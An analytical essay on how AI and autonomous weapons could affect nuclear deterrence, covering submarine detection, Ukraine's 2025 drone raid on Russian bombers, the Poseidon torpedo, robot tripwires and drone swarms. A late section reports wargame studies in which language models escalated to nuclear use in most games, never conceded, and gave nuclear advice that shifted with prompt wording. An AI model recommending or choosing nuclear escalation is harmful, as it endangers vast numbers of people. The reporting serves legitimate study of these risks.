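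Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, reaches a similar conclusion after examining quantum sensors, AI, sensors in space and advanced acoustics. He finds that only the use of AI to pick out faint sounds improves detection, and that the improvement is gradual. This contradicts Pimpale, whose plan relies on satellites to find the submarines before drones follow them. Sanchez is the better guide to foreseeable technology because his article appeared in a leading academic journal and concentrates on this question, while Pimpale covers a whole war plan in a few pages. Neither can rule out a method nobody has thought of yet, and Winter-Levy concedes that AI might invent one.

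Cote (2019) says that whether submarines are getting harder to hide depends on whose they are, who is looking for them and where. In *New Era or New Error?* (2019), Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas object that Lieber and Press give no valid technical reason to think that American submarines are vulnerable. The Cold War successes that Lieber and Press cite were against noisy Soviet submarines that had to pass through narrow waters to reach the Atlantic. Winter-Levy accepts that the US Navy was good at tracking them, but says it was never good enough to disarm the Soviet Union, which also had hundreds of missiles on land.

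An attacker might instead try to block the order to retaliate. Winter-Levy thinks cyberattacks are the most plausible way for AI to do this, and the hardest to assess. They might only delay a response, but that would give the attacker more time to hunt submarines and trucks. Some command bunkers lie about 700 metres underground, where even a direct nuclear hit might not destroy them. Britain's letters of last resort and Russia's Perimeter exist in case the leadership is gone.

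Missile defence could make up for an imperfect attack if it stopped the few missiles that survived. Interceptors have less than half an hour to pick out real warheads from decoys travelling at 20 times the speed of sound. Winter-Levy says the United States is considering spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. AI could get better at telling warheads from decoys, but an enemy can usually build another decoy more cheaply than the United States can build another interceptor. Pimpale's argument depends on AI reversing that cost advantage.

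### A deterrent that only looks vulnerable

Geist and Lohn think a tracking system could do harm even if it never worked well, because a government that believes an enemy can find its missiles may feel it has to launch them before they are destroyed. A system that almost works might therefore be more dangerous than one that does. Participants in RAND's workshops agreed that the riskiest time would be just after AI had created a new capability, when nobody yet knew how reliable it was.

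Russia may already have reacted in this way. Geist and Lohn describe its decision to build Sarmat, a large silo-based missile that would be unlikely to survive an attack unaided. Russia had planned to rely more on mobile missiles, but its leaders came to fear that the United States could find them. A missile that cannot survive an attack has to be launched before the attack arrives, which gives leaders only minutes to decide whether a warning is real. *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence* (2025), a summary of Winter-Levy and Lalwani's article, adds that a government afraid of AI attacks on its command systems may want fewer steps between a warning and a launch, with automatic launch as the extreme case.

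Even a vulnerable arsenal may deter an attack. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* explains that optimists think an attacker has to take even a small chance of nuclear retaliation seriously. On that view, a 10 percent chance that a submarine survives to retaliate would stop almost any government. It might not stop one that believed it was about to be attacked anyway, since waiting would look even worse.

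Geist and Lohn suggest that governments could agree not to station weapons suited to a disarming attack within a certain distance of mobile launchers. Inspectors could check for missile batteries or aircraft near a border. Small drones would be much harder to find, as Ukraine showed in 2025.

### Ukraine's attack on Russia's bombers

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service, the SBU, attacked several air bases in Russia with small drones that it had smuggled into the country inside wooden cabins on trucks. The drivers parked near the bases, the roofs of the cabins opened by remote control, and the drones flew out. One of the bases, Belaya in Siberia, is more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. Ukraine called the operation Spider's Web and had spent about a year and a half preparing it.

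Ukraine said it had used 117 drones and hit 41 aircraft, including about a third of the bombers that carry Russia's long-range cruise missiles. American officials estimated soon afterwards that the drones had hit up to 20 aircraft and destroyed about ten. Commercial satellite images showed roughly a dozen destroyed or badly damaged. Even the lowest estimate is a heavy loss, because Russia no longer builds the Tu-95 or the Tu-22M3, the two bomber types hit hardest.

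President Zelensky said that each drone in the attack had its own pilot, who controlled it through Russia's mobile phone network. According to the SBU, software could take over and follow a planned route to the target if the connection dropped. Nobody outside the operation knows how often that happened. The attack therefore relied mainly on smuggling and remote control, with some of the last-mile autonomy that is common at the front.

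The drone attack on Russia's bombers confirmed one part of the RAND model, that cheap conventional weapons can destroy nuclear delivery systems if they start from close enough. But the bombers were the easiest targets in Russia's nuclear force, because they stood still in the open at bases that anyone could see on satellite photographs. The drones hit no submarines, silos or mobile missiles, and Russia could still have destroyed any country the next day. A disarming attack would have to repeat the operation against hundreds of better-protected targets within minutes, and it could fail if a single truck caught fire or aroused a policeman's suspicion.

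Greater autonomy would remove some of the obstacles. Drones that recognised their targets themselves would not need 117 pilots or the enemy's phone network, and they could wait near a garage or a forest road for a missile truck to appear. This is speculation, and battery life and weather would limit drones left waiting outdoors. But governments that rely on mobile missiles now have good reason to search for hidden drones around their bases, though searches could miss some.

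Russia's threats also failed to prevent the attack. Kritik Bakış's *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* notes that Moscow had long said a conventional attack on its strategic forces could bring a nuclear response, yet Russia did not use nuclear weapons after Ukraine attacked. The article describes this as part of a wider failure of nuclear deterrence, but Ukraine had no nuclear weapons and was not trying to disarm Russia, so the attack didn't test what Russia would do if its whole deterrent were in danger.

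### Poseidon, a weapon meant to guarantee retaliation

Autonomy can also make a deterrent harder to defeat. Poseidon is a Russian torpedo about 24 metres long, powered by a nuclear reactor and armed with a nuclear warhead. A submarine would release it to cross an ocean by itself and explode at an enemy's coast. Nilsen (2026), in *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time*, describes it as a second-strike weapon, for use after the two sides have exchanged nuclear missiles.

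Russia's Poseidon torpedo is an answer to missile defence, since interceptors in the air or in orbit cannot stop a torpedo. Geist and Lohn trace it to Russian fears that American weapons could destroy most of Russia's missiles and that defences could stop the rest. Because radio hardly works underwater, the torpedo needs enough autonomy to navigate and avoid hunters without help. People would choose its target before launch, which makes it closer in that respect to a very long-range missile than to a drone that searches for something to attack.

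Russian television first showed the design for Poseidon in November 2015, supposedly by accident, on a briefing paper for President Vladimir Putin. Russia tested a prototype in the Arctic a year later, according to Centrum.cz's *Nosič jaderného Armageddonu*, and has since used both surface ships and the submarine Belgorod to take the weapon to sea for tests. In late October 2025 Putin claimed the first test in which a submarine launched a Poseidon and the weapon's reactor started. He said the reactor ran for a certain time, which is far from enough to show that the weapon can cross an ocean.

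The submarine built to carry the Poseidon torpedo is also unfinished. Russia began work on the Khabarovsk in 2014 and planned to have it in service by 2020. It launched the hull in November 2025, and Russian military bloggers reported that the submarine first went to sea on 17 August 2026. It still has to undergo further trials before the navy accepts it, according to El Cronista's *Russia moves forward with tests of the Khabarovsk submarine*. The submarine can reportedly carry six of the torpedoes. Russia has started building a second submarine of the same class and plans a third.

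Most of the performance figures are Russian claims or outside estimates. The figures usually given are a range of 10,000 kilometres, a depth of 1,000 metres and a top speed of 185 kilometres an hour, though Geist and Lohn suggest a speed of perhaps 100 kilometres an hour. Estimates of the warhead's yield run from 2 to 100 megatons, a range too wide to give much idea of the damage. Experts dispute whether the explosion could raise the radioactive tidal wave that some accounts describe.

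Poseidon does nothing to protect Russia's deterrent from detection, because it has to travel on a submarine. Russia will have very few submarines that can carry it, such as the Khabarovsk, and an enemy that could find missile submarines could presumably find these too. Poseidon would add most to Russia's deterrent if the United States built an effective missile defence but the sea stayed as hard to search as it is now. Even then, other governments may misread its purpose. Geist and Lohn think that Russia probably intended it as a last resort, but many Western observers saw a doomsday weapon meant to poison whole coastlines.

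A Poseidon would also be slow. At 100 kilometres an hour, it would take just over four days to travel 10,000 kilometres, and at its claimed top speed more than two. By then, both governments could be gone, or the survivors could have agreed to stop fighting. Unlike a missile, which lands too soon for a ceasefire to matter, the torpedo could still be travelling after the war ended, and at a depth of 1,000 metres it would have no practical way to receive a recall.

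## Whether robot armies change what nuclear threats can prevent

A country whose nuclear forces would survive a first strike can credibly threaten to retaliate for an attack on its own cities, but its promise to risk those cities for an ally is harder to believe. During the Cold War the United States backed that promise by stationing soldiers where a Soviet army would have to fight them, and it still keeps troops in South Korea and Europe partly for this reason. Robots could take over much of what those troops do.

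### Tripwires made of machines

Thomas Schelling argued in *Arms and Influence* that the few thousand American soldiers in West Berlin could not have held the city against the Soviet forces around it, but that their deaths would make it very hard for Washington not to respond. Strategists call such a force a tripwire. Soviet leaders could foresee that an attack would kill Americans, that the deaths would draw the United States into a larger war, and that this war might become nuclear.

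An attack on a garrison of robots would kill no soldiers, so an American president could treat a few thousand destroyed machines as lost equipment. An enemy would know this before attacking.

Dan Reiter and Paul Poast argue in *The Truth About Tripwires* (2021) that small tripwire garrisons deter poorly even when made up of human soldiers, because an attacker can seize territory before help arrives and because soldiers' deaths do not reliably bring their government into a war. If they are right, replacing such a garrison with robots would weaken deterrence only slightly, and might strengthen it if there were enough robots to stop an invasion.

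*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) describes a RAND wargame about a future conflict in East Asia. The game suggested that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, as Schelling's reasoning implies. But players did not necessarily see the switch to uncrewed forces as a sign of weaker commitment to an ally. They also signalled resolve in a new way, by changing how much autonomy they gave their machines. The game was exploratory, so it shows what players might do but not how often. Wong and colleagues recommend playing more scenarios.

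Letting a robot garrison fire by itself could convince an enemy that the garrison will fight, but it would not show that the government would start a larger war after losing it. To make that automatic too, the government would have to connect the robots' defeat to its nuclear forces, which comes close to Kahn's computer with its list of punishable offences. That connection might make the threat of a larger war believable. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that automation can make nuclear threats more credible because it reduces human control. But the connection would also mean that a border clash or a software fault could cause a nuclear war.

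### How governments respond to losing a drone

In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the loss. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, finds a similar contrast in American history. After North Korea shot down a reconnaissance plane in 1969, killing 31 Americans, the United States mobilised a large force. When Iran destroyed a $130 million US Navy drone in 2019, President Trump said it would have made a "big, big difference" if someone had been aboard, and the United States responded with a cyberattack.

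Real incidents differ in many ways at once, so Lin-Greenberg ran an experiment in which only the aircraft changed. He recruited 28 people with military experience and randomly assigned them to seven teams. Each team had 30 minutes to plan a response to a scenario in which the fictional country of Katunia shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft over a neighbouring US ally. Four teams learned that the aircraft was an unarmed Predator drone. The other three learned that it was a small crewed plane and that all four people aboard had died.

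All three teams that lost a crew recommended military strikes, and none of the four that lost a drone did. The drone teams proposed measures such as public condemnation, threats of sanctions, fighter escorts for later flights and a show of force. The sample is tiny, but if three of the seven teams would have chosen strikes regardless of which aircraft they lost, the chance that random assignment put exactly those three in the crewed group is 1 in 35, or about 3 percent. A survey experiment with military officers supported the finding.

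The discussions help explain the difference. All four drone teams worried that retaliation might cause unwanted escalation. Two of the three crewed teams shared this worry but recommended strikes anyway. Two of the crewed teams also wanted to punish Katunia, a wish that none of the drone teams expressed.

This restraint is reassuring in an incident between two nuclear powers, but it is a problem for a tripwire, which depends on the anger that the drone teams did not feel. But the experiment does not show how a government would respond to the defeat of a whole robot garrison. Katunia destroyed one unarmed aircraft and took no territory, whereas an army that overran the robots would also have invaded an ally. Lin-Greenberg expects restraint to weaken if repeated losses seriously damage a country's ability to fight.

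### Whether wars become easier to start

A government that would lose only machines may also find it easier to send them. According to *The Remote Revolution*, from Boston University's Pardee School, Lin-Greenberg expects drones to make confrontations more frequent but generally less intense. His wargames tested only the response to a loss, so they support the claim about intensity more directly than the one about frequency.

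Simmons-Edler and colleagues worry most that autonomous weapons will make wars more frequent. They assume, generously, that the weapons obey the law of war and kill no more civilians than human soldiers do, but still expect them to make the world less stable. If robots halved the deaths in a typical war but governments fought more than twice as many wars, more people would die overall. They also fear that major powers will have small clashes that neither government considers dangerous until one clash grows into a larger war.

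They also suggest that a weaker country with no invading soldiers to kill might turn to terrorism, assassination or attacks on the invader's civilians, because those would still cause deaths on the invader's side. If so, removing soldiers from the battlefield could move some of the killing to cities. Their main proposal is to keep a significant number of people on the battlefield beside the machines, which would also preserve part of a tripwire.

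The evidence for this argument about incentives is mixed. Lin-Greenberg cites research finding that American presidents, officials and the public are more willing to use drones than crewed aircraft. But Russia has kept fighting in Ukraine despite hundreds of thousands of casualties, so the expected loss of soldiers doesn't always restrain a government. A war fought by machines would still cost money and expose leaders to sanctions, defeat and retaliation.

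Strategists have long suspected that two nuclear powers may feel freer to fight small wars because each expects the other to avoid a large one, an idea known as the stability–instability paradox. Drones give such powers more ways to fight below the level that might bring a nuclear response. In May 2025 India and Pakistan sent large numbers of drones at each other during four days of fighting. Their nuclear arsenals did not prevent the drone attacks, although fear of nuclear war may have helped to end the conflict quickly. Both countries also used missiles and crewed aircraft, so the effect of the drones alone cannot be isolated.

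### Escalation at machine speed

People can show restraint after a loss only if they have time to decide. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017), the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the political scientist Frank Sauer argue that autonomous forces could take that time away, a danger Scharre calls a flash war. In a crisis, two swarms might operate close together, each programmed to respond at once because the slower side could lose everything. The shooting might start because of a malfunction or because software mistook a glint of sunlight for a missile launch.

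Michael Horowitz argues in *When Speed Kills* (2019) that a government that expects to lose a very fast war may want to strike first, or give its machines more freedom than it otherwise would. This fear can have the same effect even if the enemy's weapons are slower than the government believes. But Horowitz also points out that armed forces want weapons they can control, since an unpredictable weapon endangers its owner too.

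In RAND's wargame, the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that players had not intended. Wong and colleagues also expect machines to be worse than people at reading signals between governments, especially signs that one side wants to de-escalate. A ship that turns away may be offering peace or moving to a better firing position, and an officer who knows the political background is more likely than a machine to tell which.

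Lin-Greenberg's results suggest a limit to this danger. If two swarms destroyed each other in a minute over empty sea, leaders on both sides could still decide that the lost machines were not worth a war. They would lose that chance if the swarms also had standing orders to attack the enemy's bases in response. Restraint would be much harder if the swarms had killed a ship's crew or hit a radar that warns of nuclear attack. A government can therefore reduce the risk by keeping fast-reacting machines away from crewed forces and nuclear systems, and by requiring a person to approve any attack outside the original area.

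### Drone swarms as a rival deterrent

A government without nuclear weapons might hope to deter attacks by threatening to release a drone swarm against enemy cities. In *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?* (2020), Zachary Kallenborn, an American analyst of drone warfare, argued that armed, fully autonomous swarms belong in the same category as nuclear, chemical and biological weapons because they could cause mass harm and their users could not reliably keep them from killing civilians.

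Even if Kallenborn is right about the category, a swarm would probably be a weaker deterrent than a nuclear arsenal, judging from how the two kinds of weapon work. Planners can estimate fairly closely what a nuclear warhead of a given size would do to a city. The damage from a swarm depends on the weather and the enemy's defences, so an enemy can more easily persuade itself that it would cope.

Defences also improve with practice. The hit rate of Ukraine's guided rockets fell from about 70 percent to 8. The same fall would cut the expected hits from a force of 1,000 drones from 700 to 80. A government could show off its swarm to make the threat believable, but the enemy would then learn how to stop it. A nuclear test helps an enemy's defences much less.

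It can be harder to tell who sent a drone swarm than who launched a ballistic missile. Warning satellites can detect where a missile takes off, while drones might emerge from a truck or shipping container in the country they attack. Ukraine claimed responsibility for its raid on Russia's bombers, but another government might say nothing and leave investigators with wreckage full of parts sold all over the world. A victim that doesn't know whom to blame cannot carry out a nuclear threat against the right country. Anonymous attacks are of little use as a deterrent, though, because an enemy has to know whose warning to obey.

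Control matters because a threat deters an enemy only if the enemy believes that holding back will keep it safe. A swarm that might attack anyway, because of a hack or a software fault, weakens that belief. Nuclear weapons carry this risk too, but most governments that have them keep a person in charge of each launch decision, and a few hundred warheads are easier to guard than millions of drones.

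An enemy might find the threat of a drone swarm easier to believe than a nuclear threat, particularly in a limited dispute. A government can send 50 drones or 50,000, and even the larger number would do less damage than a nuclear strike on a city. Swarms could therefore deter some attacks that nuclear threats do not, such as a raid on a border town, but they would be a poor substitute for a nuclear arsenal meant to prevent the destruction of the country.

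### Whether threats work on AI decision-makers

Anyone making these threats assumes that a person will receive them. A drone that compares camera images with a stored list of targets cannot take a threat into account. AI that reads messages and compares possible actions might be able to, and researchers have recently tested large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, in this role. James Johnson, a specialist in nuclear strategy, argues that even AI used only for advice would be fundamentally destabilising if it replaced human critical thinking, empathy and intuition.

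Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both models announced an intention and then secretly chose one of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

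Payne reports that at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games and threatened a strategic nuclear attack in 76 percent. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, however badly it was losing. Threats usually failed to make the opponent de-escalate:

| What one model had done | Number of cases | Opponent then de-escalated |
|---|---|---|
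| Taken any nuclear-level action, including a warning | 268 | 25% |
| Issued a conditional threat ("if you do this, we will do that") | 285 | 27% |
| Taken an action at or above the level of a limited nuclear strike | 28 | 14% |

The paper's main text gives 18 percent for the last row, but an appendix gives 14 percent (4 of 28). All these percentages would be more informative alongside how often the models de-escalated when nobody had threatened them.

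A threat can also fail because opponents have learned to expect restraint. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 had the larger nuclear force but usually acted with restraint. Its opponents came to predict more of the same, and it lost all four of those games against the other models. With a deadline, it escalated much further and won six games out of eight, and opponents that had learned to expect restraint were sometimes badly wrong. Deterrents run by people have the same weakness, since an enemy judges a threat partly by past behaviour and may not notice that circumstances have changed.

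The rules of Payne's game encouraged escalation. Territory went to the side that had escalated further, and a threat against cities counted fully only after someone had crossed the threshold of nuclear use. The models did not see the numerical scores, but they could see the territory change hands. In one scenario, they were told that whoever struck first would probably survive and that hesitation meant annihilation. The 95 percent figure may also overstate actual nuclear use, because it counts every action at or above a limited nuclear strike on the scale, including a threat against cities and a final warning.

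All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and in the other two cases a rule that simulates accidents raised GPT-5.2's choice to the maximum. A forum critique, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects that both of those games then ended at once, so the models had no chance to respond to the accident. Payne acknowledges the role of the accident rule and says that 21 games are too few to establish every finding with statistical confidence.

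Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that such games provide data about language models but not about how people would behave in a crisis. They find the escalation unsurprising because the models learned from texts that contain much more about threats and resolve than about backing down. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, and their private doubts rarely reach the training data.

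A much larger test found less escalation. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 expert-written scenarios, in many versions, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 percent of answers. Most of those answers were threats, and no model chose nuclear use more than 1.9 percent of the time.

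Part of the gap between the two studies comes from what they count. Games in Payne's tournament averaged about 31 decisions across both sides. If each decision carried an independent 1.9 percent chance of nuclear use, about 45 percent of games would include at least one use. The rest of the gap probably comes from differences in the models, the scenarios, the scoring and the way each side's moves provoked the other.

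For deterrence, the models' inconsistency may matter more than their aggression. When Jensen and colleagues asked the same question five times, all five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the crisis prompts. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), all eight models escalated more after wording that emphasised coercion, while wording about law and self-determination reduced escalation. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) changed only the language of the prompt, and Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often in Japanese than in English.

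A government that wants to deter an enemy has to predict how the enemy will respond to a threat, and human leaders are already hard to predict. If an AI adviser's recommendation can change with the language or phrasing of a report, the government making the threat cannot know what advice the enemy's leaders will get. These tests give little reason to rely on threats against an AI that makes its own decisions, but they do not show that AI is impossible to deter. The models sometimes did de-escalate, and newer ones may behave differently.

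### When nobody is left to threaten

Leaders who send robots to fight can still lose their own lives, cities and power. While they are alive, a nuclear threat can deter them from attacking another nuclear power much as it would if they commanded soldiers. Robot armies weaken promises to defend allies more than they weaken this deterrence, and they may encourage attacks that seem too minor for a nuclear response.

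Once the leaders are dead, a threat can work only on somebody who can stop the machines. An enemy could threaten to bomb the surviving towns unless the robots withdrew, but survivors without the recall codes could not comply. The threat would not change the behavior of a machine with a fixed program. An AI commander designed to protect its country's population might respond to a threat against that population, but only while some of those people were still alive.

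A government with nuclear weapons could still use them to blow up the remaining robots, at least where enough had gathered in one place, but this would not deter the others.
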